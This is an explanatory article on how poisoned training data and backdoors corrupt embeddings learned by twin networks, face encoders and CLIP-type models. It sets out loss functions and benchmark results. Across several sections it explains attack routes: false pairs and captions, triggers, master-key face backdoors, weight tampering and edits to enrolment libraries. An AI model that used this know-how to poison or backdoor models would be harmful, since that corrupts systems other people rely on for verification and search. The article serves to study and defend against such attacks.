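# How poisoned data and backdoors corrupt contrastive and metric-learning embeddings

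## Embeddings, twin networks and attacks on training

Metric learning trains a neural network to measure how similar inputs are. The network turns each input (a face, a voice, an image, a text) into a list of numbers, and training places the lists for similar inputs close together. Door cameras use this to recognize faces. Ring's *Familiar Faces*, a feature of Amazon's doorbells and home cameras, collects the faces that pass the door in a library. Once the owner names a face, the phone shows "Chris at Front Door" instead of "Person at Front Door". The library holds up to 50 people, and Ring warns that the feature can misidentify people.

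A feature of this kind usually works by comparing numbers. According to the digital-rights group EFF, the company typically converts a photo of the face into a series of numbers and saves it, then computes a new series at the next visit and looks for a match among the saved ones. EFF calls the series a faceprint, while researchers call it an embedding, the vector that a trained network assigns to an input. They call the network an encoder (in face recognition, also a feature extractor). Storing Chris's reference embedding is called enrolment. In verification, the system checks whether a visitor is Chris by measuring the distance between the new embedding and the stored one, and accepts the visitor if the distance is below a threshold.

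*FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) describes a Google face-recognition system that represents each face as a vector of 128 numbers, scaled to length 1 so that every face is a point on the surface of a sphere. The squared distance between two such points is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, and it ranges from 0 for identical embeddings to 4 for opposite ones. On a handful of example photos with awkward lighting and poses, a threshold of 1.1 (an angle of about 63 degrees) classified every pair correctly. Someone has to choose this threshold, and raising it makes the system accept more strangers as matches, while lowering it makes the system reject more true matches.

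Chris need not have been in the encoder's training data. Ring (2025) told EFF that it does not use biometric data from the feature for model training, so naming a new visitor adds an entry to the library without changing the network. Researchers call this open-set use, meaning that the people the system is used on were not in its training data. This is normal in face and voice verification, and it explains much of how these networks are designed.

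### Twin networks, from signatures to faces

An early twin network came from a credit-card project at AT&T Bell Laboratories. In *Signature Verification using a "Siamese" Time Delay Neural Network*, Bromley, Guyon and colleagues (1994) wanted to check signatures written on a pen tablet against a record of at most 80 bytes, small enough for the card's magnetic strip. They fed each of two signatures into its own copy of one network, with identical weights, and compared the two output vectors by the cosine of the angle between them. They called this arrangement "Siamese", and it is also commonly called a twin network.

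Training used up to 7,701 pairs of signatures. For two genuine signatures by the same person, the target cosine between their vectors was 1, meaning the vectors pointed the same way. If one signature was a forgery, the target was −0.9 or −1, meaning nearly or exactly opposite directions. Pairs that training pulls together are now called positive pairs, and those it pushes apart are called negative pairs. Half of the signature pairs were positive. Most of the negative pairs contained a genuine signature and a deliberate forgery, and the rest contained a genuine signature and another person's ordinary signature.

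Only one copy of the network is needed after training. To verify a signature, Bromley and colleagues ran that copy and compared its output with a simple statistical model of the signer's last six signatures, so building this model was effectively enrolment. With the threshold set to catch 80% of forgeries, their best network accepted 95.5% of genuine signatures.

In 2005 Chopra, Hadsell and LeCun applied the idea to faces in *Learning a Similarity Metric Discriminatively, with Application to Face Verification*, and explained why it suits them. A conventional classifier has a fixed list of categories and needs training examples of each. A face system may have to handle thousands of people, with a few photos of each, and most of them appear only after training. A network that learns from pairs whether two photos show the same person doesn't need a fixed list. Chopra and colleagues trained theirs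 on 140,000 pairs, half positive and half negative, and tested it on 40 people it had never processed, in photos that included dark glasses and scarves. The method worked on these new faces, though its errors were large by later standards. At a threshold that accepted 10% of impostor pairs, the system rejected 11% of genuine ones.

Chopra and colleagues also explain why negative pairs are necessary. A network trained only on positive pairs can reach a perfect score by giving every face the same embedding. All distances are then zero, so the system accepts everybody.

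Which inputs end up close together therefore depends on the training pairs. A false positive pair, joining photos of two different people, pulls their embeddings together just as a correct pair would, so an attacker can corrupt the embeddings by supplying false pairs.

### Poison, triggers and what the attacker wants

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term data poisoning for attacks in which somebody controls part of the training data, by inserting examples or by modifying existing ones. The share under the attacker's control is the poison rate. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write it as

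α = P / (P + B),

where P is the number of poisoned examples and B the number of benign ones. Three hundred poisoned images in a set of three million make a rate of 0.01%.

Poisoning rates can be misread because they may be measured in pairs for a twin network and in images for another system. Some papers also give percentages and others plain fractions. *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) reports success at a ratio of 0.01, which is one training pair in a hundred, or a hundred times 0.01%.

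Poisoning attacks have different goals. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to fail on one chosen input. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, did this to a CLIP-type network, which learns from captioned web images and places images and text in a shared space. They chose a photograph and an unrelated category, then added copies of the photograph to the training data with captions that fit the category. Three such examples among three million were enough for the trained model to put the photograph in the wrong category 40% of the time. Overall accuracy did not measurably fall.

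A backdoor is a more ambitious attack that makes the model fail on any input containing a trigger, a feature the attacker chooses, while other inputs go through normally. NIST traces the idea to work from 2017 in which Gu and colleagues put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The trained model then assigned any image with the patch to that class. A trigger can also be a physical object, such as sunglasses or earrings, or even a person's own face. The attacker has to plant the association during training and then present the trigger during use. Presenting it to a live camera is harder than it sounds, because every visit produces a new picture and the backdoor has to respond to all of them.

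Untargeted poisoning makes the whole embedding worse, placing similar items too far apart or dissimilar ones too close together. NIST classes this as an "availability" attack because it aims to make the system unusable. It gives an old example from spam filtering, in which attackers sent spam full of words from legitimate mail until the retrained filter began to block legitimate mail as well. Routine accuracy checks usually reveal this kind of damage, but targeted poisoning and backdoors are designed to pass them.

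An attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the result the attacker intended. Studies measure it in different ways, so two rates of 40% may not be comparable. In their overview, Guo and colleagues define it for classifiers as the share of test inputs from outside the target class that are assigned to that class when the trigger is added. Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models for their experiment and counted the share of poisoned models that misplaced the chosen photograph, so their 40% describes the odds that one poisoning attempt works. A verification system has no target class, so a study has to count something like the share of false matches that the system accepts.

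### Four ways in

What an attacker can achieve depends heavily on what they can change. The weakest attacker can only add data to a collection that others assemble and train on. This is the usual situation for encoders that learn from web scrapes. Carlini and Terzis point out that no human reviews such data before training, and according to NIST an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use. Classifier research often restricts the attacker further with the "clean-label" condition, under which the attacker supplies examples but someone else labels them. This condition applies differently to embeddings, because unlabelled images have no labels to protect and the person who posts a captioned image normally writes the caption too.

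An attacker who controls training can do far more. In the master-key study, Guo and colleagues assume full control of the data, the labels and the optimisation algorithm. They concede that this may seem a strong assumption, but note that some companies pay a service provider to train their models. The customer can test the finished network on ordinary inputs, but a backdoor does not show on these. Nobody outside the provider looks at the training set, so the attacker has little reason to limit the poison rate except to preserve the network's normal behaviour. Ranking such an attack against web poisoning by poison rate alone therefore makes little sense.

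An attacker can also edit a model's weights after training. The overview by Guo and colleagues mentions this route in a sentence and sets it aside as less common. It deserves more attention for encoders, because so many developers download one and build on top of it. Anyone who hosts or repackages the file, or breaks into where it is stored, could alter the weights without having had any part in the original training. NIST warns that organisations grow more vulnerable as they come to rely on pre-trained models.

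Finally, corrupted enrolment can cause misidentification even when the encoder is sound, because recognition depends on stored references that ordinary users can change. Google's Nest camera help page, *Learn about familiar face detection*, states that all members of a home have access to the face library and may be able to categorise the faces in it. The app also lets users merge profiles and move photos between them. Ring allows only the account owner to make these changes, and advises owners to remove photos of other people that end up in a profile, to keep recognition accurate. A housemate who filed their own photos under Chris's name might well be announced as Chris, though this is inferred from the permissions and is not a documented attack. If Ring's statement about training holds, the library is the only part of the system that a person at the door could influence just by being there.

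Attacks on enrolment do not fit neatly into the standard taxonomy. NIST defines poisoning as an attack on the training stage, and its list of six attacker capabilities has no separate entry for tampering with stored references. This may be because ordinary classifiers have no stored references.

### Moving points that someone else will read

An attacker can put the wrong answer directly into a classifier's training data. A picture of a cat labelled "dog" pushes the model towards "dog", which is one of its outputs. An encoder outputs positions in an embedding space instead of labels. Carlini and Terzis regard this as the one important difficulty in attacking contrastive models, which learn by pulling some items together and pushing others apart. The attacker can only try to control where the encoder places an image, and hope that a later step, outside their control, produces the wrong result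 from that position.

That later step may be a distance threshold in a door camera, a search engine that returns the nearest document, or a downstream classifier trained on top of the fixed encoder. CLIP-type models are often used without such a classifier. They compare the image's embedding with the embeddings of short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog", which is called zero-shot classification. Carlini and Terzis assume that the attacker cannot see the data or training method used for the downstream classifier.

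Suppose the door camera used FaceNet's embeddings and the threshold of 1.1. To pass as Chris, an impostor would need an embedding within about 63 degrees of the one Chris has on file. But Chris had not enrolled when the encoder was being trained, and the attacker may never have heard of Chris. The attacker must therefore either choose a victim in advance and get hold of photos, or find a way to make one face match everybody. Guo and colleagues took the second approach in their master-key attack, which they designed to work even on people who enrol after the backdoor is in place.

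Carlini and Terzis found direct evidence that an attack's success depends on the classifier applied to the embeddings as well as on the encoder. They tested their poisoned encoders with both zero-shot classification and a linear classifier trained on the embeddings of 50,000 ordinary images. Under targeted poisoning, the two methods failed together. Under the backdoor attack, the trigger sometimes fooled the zero-shot classifier but not the linear one, even though both used the same encoder. They do not explain this difference and leave it to later work. A success rate measured with one classifier is therefore weak evidence about another.

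The same separation lets an attacker reach many products through one corrupted encoder, without knowing what any of them are for. Retraining on clean data may not remove the corruption. NIST describes "latent" backdoors, which are designed to survive even when the new owner retrains the last few layers of the network this way.

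## The objectives that shape an embedding

An encoder's weights start random, and training adjusts them to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the embeddings are badly placed. After each batch of examples, the training program computes the gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the push on each embedding, and changes the weights slightly to move the embeddings that way. Every loss described below requires information about which items belong together. The formulas don't check whether this information is true, so a poisoner tries to make it false.

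### Pair labels

Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, set out the pairwise contrastive loss. If D is the distance between two embeddings, the loss for one pair is

L = ½ D² for a positive pair,

L = ½ max(0, m − D)² for a negative pair,

where m, the margin, is a distance that the designer chooses in advance. The gradient pulls a positive pair together with a force equal to D, so the pull grows with the distance. It pushes a negative pair apart with a force of m − D, which is strongest when the two embeddings coincide and disappears once they are m apart. Hadsell and colleagues compare this to a system of springs, in which some springs only attract and others only repel.

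Suppose the margin is 1 and photos of two different people lie 1.2 apart. With the correct label, no force acts on them. If someone changes the label to "same person", the loss pulls them together with a force of 1.2, twelve times the force on a correctly labeled same-person pair that training has brought to a distance of 0.1.

The pair labels can come from manual labelling or from prior knowledge, for example that two video frames were taken moments apart. An experiment by Hadsell and colleagues shows how strongly these labels shape the embedding. They trained a network on handwritten 4s and 9s, together with copies shifted sideways by 3 or 6 pixels. When they labelled only the images with the most similar pixels as positive pairs, the embeddings split into five clusters, one for each horizontal position. They then used the same images but added positive pairs that joined digits to shifted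 copies, and the five clusters merged.

### Triplets and hard examples

Hoffer and Ailon (2014) pointed out in *Deep Metric Learning Using Triplet Network* that a pair label also depends on context. Two people count as similar in a collection of random objects, but as dissimilar in a collection of faces. They therefore trained on triplets of an anchor, a positive example from the same class and a negative example from another class. This requires only that the anchor be closer to the positive than to the negative. On handwritten digits, a simple classifier reached 99.54% accuracy with the triplet embeddings and 97.9% with those of a twin network trained on pairs.

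FaceNet adds a margin to this comparison. Its triplet loss is

L = max(0, D₊² − D₋² + m),

where D₊ is the distance from the anchor to the positive, D₋ is the distance from the anchor to the negative, and m is 0.2. The loss is zero once the negative's squared distance exceeds the positive's by the margin. Until then, the gradient moves the anchor towards the positive and away from the negative.

Most random triplets already satisfy the margin and contribute nothing to training, so Schroff and colleagues used hard-example mining, which looks for triplets whose positive is far from the anchor or whose negative is close to it. They warned against mining the whole training set, because mislabelled and badly photographed faces would dominate the hardest examples. Instead they mined within batches of about 1,800 faces, with around 40 photos of each sampled person. They used all the positive pairs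 in a batch and mined only the negatives.

Choosing the very hardest negatives could make the model collapse early in training, giving every face the same embedding. Schroff and colleagues therefore preferred "semi-hard" negatives, which are farther from the anchor than the positive is, but by less than the margin. With a margin of 0.2 and a positive at a squared distance of 0.5, a semi-hard negative is between 0.5 and 0.7.

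Here identity labels determine which photos form positive pairs, so one false label produces many false pairs. If someone files a photo of Alice under Bob's name, it forms a positive pair with every photo of Bob in the batch, which could be about 40 pairs. Mining the hardest positives would favour these pairs, since the embeddings of different people's faces usually lie far apart.

### One centre for each identity

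The number of possible triplets rises steeply as a dataset grows. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) gives this as a reason to train a classifier over the identities in the training set instead. During training, the classification layer holds one vector for each identity. With all vectors scaled to a fixed length, the score for an identity depends only on the angle between its vector and the photo's embedding. The vector acts as a centre for that person's photos. In a model trained with ArcFace, it lay about 14 degrees from the average of the photos' embeddings. After training, developers discard the classification layer and keep the encoder.

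An ordinary classifier only has to place each photo nearer to the right centre than to any other. Open-set use requires more. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2017), in *SphereFace*, state the ideal: the largest distance between two photos of one person should be smaller than the smallest distance between photos of different people. Large-margin softmax losses approach this by making the training task harder than plain classification. Deng and colleagues write the main versions as one formula. For one photo,

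L = −log [ exp(s·t) / ( exp(s·t) + Σ exp(s·cos θⱼ) ) ], with t = cos(m₁θ + m₂) − m₃.

θ is the angle between the photo's embedding and the centre of its labelled identity, θⱼ is the angle to the centre of another identity j, and the sum runs over all the other identities. Deng and colleagues set the constant scale s to 64. The fraction is a softmax probability, a share of the total between 0 and 1. The margins m₁, m₂ and m₃ lower the score t of the correct identity. The table gives the settings that worked best in their tests, with the score of a photo 60 degrees from its centre.

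| Loss | Margin | Score t at 60 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | none | 0.50 |
| SphereFace | angle multiplied by 1.35 | 0.16 |
| CosFace | 0.35 subtracted from the cosine | 0.15 |
| ArcFace | 0.5 radians (29 degrees) added to the angle | 0.02 |

The gradient pulls the photo towards the centre of its labelled identity, and the pull weakens as the softmax probability of that identity approaches 1. The gradient also pushes the photo away from other centres, most strongly from those with high scores. Because a margin lowers the probability of the labelled identity, the pull continues even after the photo is nearest to that identity's centre.

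Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018) object in *CosFace* that SphereFace's margin shrinks with the angle, so people who look alike get the least separation. SphereFace was also hard to train. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *SphereFace Revived* that this instability limited its use, and they propose a more stable version. ArcFace became a common choice, and *Towards Fair Face Verification* (2023) describes it as widely applied and state of the art. Losses of this family are probably still the usual way to train face encoders in 2026.

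These losses also depend on identity labels. Deng and colleagues trained on up to 5.8 million images of 85,000 people, from a collection they had cleaned semi-automatically. Training moves the embedding of a mislabelled photo towards the wrong person's centre, and moves that centre slightly towards the photo's embedding. Attackers can use this to tie a trigger to an identity.

### Two crops of one image

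Images scraped from the web usually come without identity labels. SimCLR, a method from Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, makes its own positive pairs. It takes two random crops of each image, distorts their colours, blurs them, and treats the results as a positive pair. Crops of all the other images in the batch serve as negatives. For one crop, the loss is

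L = −log [ exp(c₊/τ) / Σ exp(cₖ/τ) ].

Here c₊ is the cosine between the embeddings of the crop and its partner. The sum runs over all candidates, meaning the partner and every negative, and cₖ is the cosine between the embeddings of the crop and candidate k. The temperature τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similar and less similar candidates. The fraction is again a softmax probability, p, which is close to 1 when the partner is far more similar to the crop than any negative is.

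Chen and colleagues named this loss NT-Xent. According to *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025), current papers usually call it InfoNCE, although the original InfoNCE loss was slightly different.

The gradient pulls the embedding towards its partner with strength (1 − p)/τ and pushes it away from each negative with strength pₖ/τ, where pₖ is that negative's softmax probability. The most similar negatives therefore get nearly all of the push, so training doesn't require a separate search for hard negatives. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, a linear classifier on embeddings trained with this loss correctly classified 63.9% of images in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. With triplet-style training, the figure was 50.9% without mining and 57.5% with semi-hard mining.

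The temperature has to suit the task. In another of their tests, accuracy was 64.4% at a temperature of 0.1, but 59.7% at 0.05 and 58.0% at 1. The scale s in the face losses works as an inverse temperature, so a scale of 64 corresponds to a temperature of about 0.016.

SimCLR benefits from large batches because they supply more negatives. A batch of 8,192 images gives each positive pair 16,382 negatives. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) introduced MoCo, which doesn't need large batches because it keeps a queue of embeddings from recent batches as negatives. A second copy of the encoder computes these embeddings. After every step, the copy's new weights are 99.9% its old weights and 0.1% the main encoder's, so the copy changes slowly and embeddings from different batches stay comparable. MoCo uses the same InfoNCE loss, with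 a temperature of 0.07.

Both methods treat two regions of one picture as a matching pair, on the assumption that they show the same thing. But whoever composes the picture decides what those regions contain. If one crop shows a trigger and the other shows an object, training pulls their embeddings together, which is the basis of attacks on unlabelled images. Large training sets are difficult to check for such pictures, and one of MoCo's held 940 million public Instagram images.

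SimCLR computes its loss on the output of a small extra network, called a projection head, which developers discard after training. They keep the embeddings from the layer before the head, which performed more than 10 percentage points better in classification than the head's output. Chen and colleagues suspect that the head removes information such as colour. A false pair therefore affects the final embeddings only through the head, and an attack that succeeds at the head's output may be weaker one layer earlier.

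*Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) describes SimCLR as a reference point for newer methods and discusses a variant that leaves the positive out of the sum. In that variant, the pull on a positive pair is always 1/τ, however well the network has learned it, so a false pair is pulled together no harder than a correct one.

### Captions

CLIP replaces the second crop with text. As *Attentive Mask CLIP* (2022) explains, each image forms a positive pair with its alt text, the description that a web page attaches to it, and negative pairs with all the other alt texts. The loss runs in both directions. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) gives it in full. For image i in a batch of N pairs, the image-to-text part is

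L(i) = −log [ exp(cᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cᵢⱼ/τ) ],

where cᵢⱼ is the cosine between image i and caption j, and the sum runs over all N captions. The text-to-image part has the same form, but compares caption i with all N images. The final loss is the average of both parts over the batch.

The gradients from a false caption therefore update both the image and text encoders, moving the picture's embedding and the caption's embedding towards each other.

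The two-way loss is still in use. *SLIP* (2025) calls it CLIP's core learning objective. *DiffCLIP* (2025) changes the attention mechanism inside the encoders but describes the same loss, with a temperature that is either fixed or learned. Text encoders for search also commonly use InfoNCE, with a question and a passage that answers it as the positive pair.

### Twin networks without negatives

Some methods train only on positive pairs and have to prevent collapse by other means. BYOL, an early example, makes two views of one image and trains one branch of the network to predict the other branch's output. The second branch is a slowly changing copy of the first, as in MoCo. "Bootstrap Your Own Latent" argued that the copy was important for preventing collapse, because accuracy fell to 0.3% without it.

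Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, found that training can work without the copy. Their method, SimSiam, uses one encoder for both views, z₁ and z₂ being its outputs, and a small extra network h, the predictor. The loss is

L = −½ cos(h(z₁), stop(z₂)) − ½ cos(h(z₂), stop(z₁)),

where cos(a, b) is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and "stop" means that the training program treats the value as a constant when it computes the gradient. The gradient then moves each prediction towards a target that stands still for that step, instead of moving both sides towards each other.

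With the stop operation, a linear classifier on SimSiam's embeddings reached 67.7% accuracy on ImageNet. Without it, the loss quickly fell to its minimum of −1, all outputs became identical and accuracy dropped to 0.1%, equivalent to random guessing among 1,000 categories. Removing the predictor also caused collapse. Removing batch normalisation, which rescales values within a batch, lowered accuracy to 34.6% but did not cause collapse.

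Why this works is less clear. Chen and He suggest that training alternates between estimating a target for each image and fitting the encoder to those targets. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) analyses the gradient and attributes the effect to "de-centering", in which one component of the gradient counteracts the part that all embeddings share and keeps it from dominating.

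These methods resemble SimCLR for a poisoner because the positive pairs come from two views of one image, so a manipulated image can supply a false pair. They use no explicit negatives to push the false partners apart, but the spread of the embeddings still matters.

### Alignment and uniformity

The InfoNCE loss splits into two terms:

L = −c₊/τ + log Σ exp(cₖ/τ).

The first term falls as positive pairs move closer together, and the second falls as the embedding moves away from the other candidates. These correspond to two properties described by Wang and Isola (2020): alignment, where views of the same item have nearby embeddings, and uniformity, where the embeddings of different items spread evenly over the sphere. A collapsed encoder has perfect alignment but no uniformity. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies alignment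 and uniformity to methods without negatives, and credits SimSiam's stop-gradient operation with providing uniformity.

False pairs corrupt an embedding through alignment, but uniformity can counteract them, according to Sun and colleagues. An attacker may put the same trigger on many pictures of, say, trucks, hoping that the encoder will associate the trigger with trucks. But training also spreads separate images apart, including the poisoned ones, which weakens the association. Sun and colleagues see this as one reason simple triggers often work poorly on unlabelled images.

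### A false pair in numbers

Suppose someone posts a photo of a cat with a caption about a dog. The temperature is 0.1, and the cosine between the photo and the false caption is 0.2. Of the three other captions in the batch, one describes a different cat and has a cosine of 0.5 with the photo, and the other two have cosines of 0.2 and 0.

Dividing each cosine by 0.1 and taking the exponential gives about 7.4 for the false caption and 148.4, 7.4 and 1 for the others, a total of 164.2. The softmax probability of the false caption is 7.4/164.2, or about 0.045, and the loss is −log 0.045, or about 3.1. The loss pulls the photo towards the dog caption with a strength of (1 − 0.045)/0.1, or about 9.5, out of a maximum of 10.

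The total push must equal this pull of 9.5, and 9.0 of it is away from the caption about the other cat. The false pair therefore moves the photo towards the wrong text and away from one that fits.

A correct pair that the network has already learned pulls much less. If the photo were paired with its true caption at a cosine of 0.9, with the same three negatives, the softmax probability would be 0.981 and the pull about 0.19. One false pair would then pull as hard as fifty correct ones. But a correct pair pulls harder if something moves its photo and caption apart. If their cosine fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the pull would rise from 0.19 to about 5.1.

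### When clean pairs outweigh false ones

The pairwise loss is the simplest case. Suppose a photo has nine correct partners at one point and one false partner elsewhere, there are no negatives, and all the partners stay fixed. The attractions balance when the photo is one tenth of the way from the correct partners to the false one.

InfoNCE behaves similarly when the same photo appears with both true and false captions. Suppose it appears n times with a true caption and k times with a false one, and both captions are among the candidates each time. The loss is lowest when the softmax probabilities of the two captions have the ratio n to k, which makes the photo's cosine similarity to the true caption higher by τ·log(n/k), where τ is the temperature. With 100 true pairings for each false one and a temperature of 0.1, the difference is about 0.46, so the photo stays clearly closer to the true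 caption. Real training is messier, because a random batch rarely contains both captions and the embeddings cannot move independently.

In this calculation, the clean pairs that matter most are those that include the attacked photo. If the photo appears nowhere else in the training data, n is zero, and even millions of correct pairs about other photos do not directly counteract the poisoned ones. This helps explain why Carlini and Terzis needed so few poisoned examples. The same applies to a trigger, since an attacker can choose a pattern that no clean example contains.

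Other photos still counteract the attack indirectly. All embeddings come from the same weights, so a change that moves one cat photo towards "dog" tends to move other cat photos too, and training on their correct captions moves them back. A large network may avoid this conflict by treating the attacked photo as an exception, which would fit the stable overall accuracy in Carlini and Terzis's experiment.

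Mining can also reduce the numerical advantage of correct triplets over false ones. Suppose one triplet in 100 is false. Late in training, perhaps only five of the 99 correct triplets still violate the margin, while the false one still does. If the training program selects only triplets that violate the margin, the false share rises from one in 100 to one in six.

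## How embeddings are tested, and what the tests miss

Each task that uses embeddings has its own measure of error. Verification, also called one-to-one or 1:1, compares just two embeddings. Its false acceptance rate is the share of impostor pairs (two different people) that the system accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of genuine pairs (two inputs from one person) that the system rejects. NIST's face evaluations use the terms false match rate and false non-match rate.

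Identification, or 1:n, compares one new face with a gallery of n enrolled people, so the chance of a false match grows with n. At a false acceptance rate of 0.001, a stranger compared with 50 enrolled people has a chance of 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, of matching at least one of them, if the comparisons are independent. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) separates two uses of such a search. In an investigation, a person reviews a list of the most similar faces, with no threshold. In identification proper, the system returns only candidates above a threshold, and the miss rate is the share of searches for enrolled people in which the right entry falls below the threshold.

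Retrieval sorts a whole collection by similarity to a query. Its usual measure, Recall@K, is the share of queries with at least one correct item among the K nearest.

Researchers also test an encoder by freezing its weights and training a linear classifier on its embeddings. This test is easier to pass than verification in one respect, because the classes only have to lie on different sides of flat boundaries. A class whose embeddings form a long thin streak can pass even if its ends are farther apart than members of different classes. Zero-shot classification needs no labelled images, but its accuracy depends on the wording of the prompts and the text encoder as well as the image encoder.

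### Choosing a threshold

Suppose the cosines between embeddings of different people follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. For two photos of the same person, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.12. These invented numbers illustrate the tradeoff between matching different people and failing to match the same person.

| Accept if the cosine is at least | Impostor pairs accepted, of 10,000 | Genuine pairs rejected, of 10,000 |
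|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 228 | 4 |
| 0.27 | 35 | 30 |
| 0.31 | 10 | 78 |
| 0.37 | 1 | 276 |

At a false acceptance rate of 0.001, the system accepts 10 of the 10,000 impostor pairs and rejects 78 genuine ones. If it accepts only one impostor pair, false rejections more than triple. At a threshold near 0.27, the false acceptance and false rejection rates are both about 0.3%, which is the equal error rate. The 2005 face network of Chopra and colleagues had an equal error rate between 10% and 11%. A detection error trade-off curve plots the false rejection rate against the false acceptance rate for every threshold, usually on a logarithmic scale. The rows of the table are four points on such a curve.

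The equal error rate is convenient because it is one number, but few security systems would operate at the threshold that produces it. In the talk *Face Recognition*, NIST biometrics researcher Grother (2026) says that a system's owner sets the threshold to implement a policy. Grother cites Apple's figure for Face ID, a false match rate of about one in a million. In the invented example, reaching that rate would require a threshold of about 0.475, which would reject 15% of genuine attempts, so a usable phone needs an encoder that separates people much better.

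A false acceptance rate is also an average over the impostor pairs the tester chose. Grother reports results for one algorithm at a fixed threshold with a nominal false match rate of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000. Among men aged 20 to 35, the rate was about 1 in 24,000 for men born in one part of the world and about 1 in 1,550 for men born in another.

Measuring a low false acceptance rate requires many impostor pairs (photos of two different people), which are easy to produce. In *SoK*, a study of backdoors in complete face-recognition systems, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) took 2,048 photos, eight each of 256 people, and compared every photo with every other. This gave 7,168 genuine pairs and 2,088,960 impostor pairs. At a false acceptance rate of 0.001, about 2,089 of the impostor pairs would be accepted. Because the pairs come from only 256 people, they support less precise estimates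 than their number suggests.

### Where the face and voice benchmarks stand

Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of news photos, has a standard list of 6,000 pairs, half of them matching. It has little room left to show improvement, since FaceNet got only about 22 pairs wrong in 2015 (99.63% accuracy). The list is also too short for security work. With 3,000 non-matching pairs, a false acceptance rate of 0.001 amounts to three errors, and a rate of one in a million is too low to measure.

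IJB-B and IJB-C are harder. They mix still photos with video frames and compare templates, each combining one or more images of a person. IJB-B has 1,845 people, with about 10,000 genuine and 8 million impostor comparisons. IJB-C extends it to 3,531 people and over 15 million impostor comparisons. Researchers usually report the false rejection rate, or its complement, at a fixed false acceptance rate such as 0.0001. On IJB-B, that rate corresponds to about 800 accepted impostor comparisons, enough for a stable estimate.

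NIST keeps its test photos secret and runs the algorithms that developers submit. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a page by a company that takes part, summarises the results as of 19 October 2026, when NIST's table listed 451 developers. These are the false rejection rates in four of its six scenarios:

| Photos compared | False acceptance rate | Best | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police mugshots | 0.001% | 0.20% | 0.44% |
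| Visa photo and border photo | 0.0001% | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Two border photos | 0.0001% | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo and unattended kiosk | 0.001% | 3.34% | 13.17% |

The best face recognition systems are very accurate on cooperative subjects, but the rest vary widely. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that a newcomer with a false rejection rate of 1.08% on border photos ranked 112th in an earlier edition this year. Search algorithms have also improved. When Grother enrolled a 2004 portrait of himself among 12 million other people, current algorithms ranked it first, with a high score, in searches using later photos of him taken in shadow and even in full profile.

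Voice embeddings are usually tested on VoxCeleb, a collection of speech from YouTube interviews. Its original verification list has about 37,700 pairs of recordings from 40 speakers, and the main measure is the equal error rate. Leading systems have had rates below 1% since about 2020. With so few speakers, a small improvement on this list may come from better results on only a few voices.

### Retrieval scores and a disputed decade of progress

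Three image collections dominate metric-learning research on retrieval: CUB-200 (200 bird species), Cars196 (196 car models) and Stanford Online Products (over 22,000 products). By convention, researchers train on half the classes and test on the other half, which makes the test open-set.

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, examined four years of claimed gains on these collections and found that most did not come from the new methods. Researchers had compared new losses on newer networks with old losses on older ones. Even before any metric learning, switching from one common pre-trained network to another raised Recall@1 on CUB-200 from 41.1% to 51.1%. Researchers also chose their settings, and often when to stop training, by checking accuracy on the test set. They copied weak baseline figures from each other, and some of these figures apparently came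 from a 2016 implementation that used only a small fraction of the pairs in each batch.

Musgrave and colleagues also objected to the measures. If a query has ten correct items in the collection, Recall@1 is 100% whether only the nearest result is correct or all ten nearest are. They proposed MAP@R instead. For a query with R correct items, MAP@R is calculated from the R nearest results. At each correct result, it takes the share of results up to and including that one that are correct, then divides the sum of these shares by R. In the ten-item example, one correct result in first place scores 10%. Correct results in first and tenth place score (1 + 2/10)/10, or 12%, while correct results in first and second place score 20%.

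They then retrained 14 methods on one network, chose the settings using held-out training classes, and repeated each final training run ten times. On CUB-200, the pairwise contrastive loss of 2006 had the highest Recall@1, 68.1%, against 67.5% for ArcFace. Published papers had claimed average relative improvements over that loss, often of more than 100%. They called the real improvement "marginal at best", which seems slightly too harsh for Cars196, where CosFace reached 85.5% and the contrastive loss 81.8%, a gap well outside the error margins. Their small batches also held back at least one method, which caught up with the rest on CUB-200 when the batch size rose from 32 to 256.

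Other researchers had similar complaints. *Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms* (Fehervari, Ravichandran and Appalaraju, 2019) had already compared methods under equal conditions and found that several performed much better than expected when well configured. *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning* (Roth, Milbich and colleagues, 2020), done at the same time as Musgrave and colleagues' work, also found the losses much closer in performance than the literature suggested. But Roth and colleagues were more hopeful about further improvement. They found that how densely a model fills its embedding space correlates with how well it handles new classes, and used this to design a training change that raised scores on several benchmarks. Musgrave and colleagues replied that neither study had dealt with tuning on the test set.

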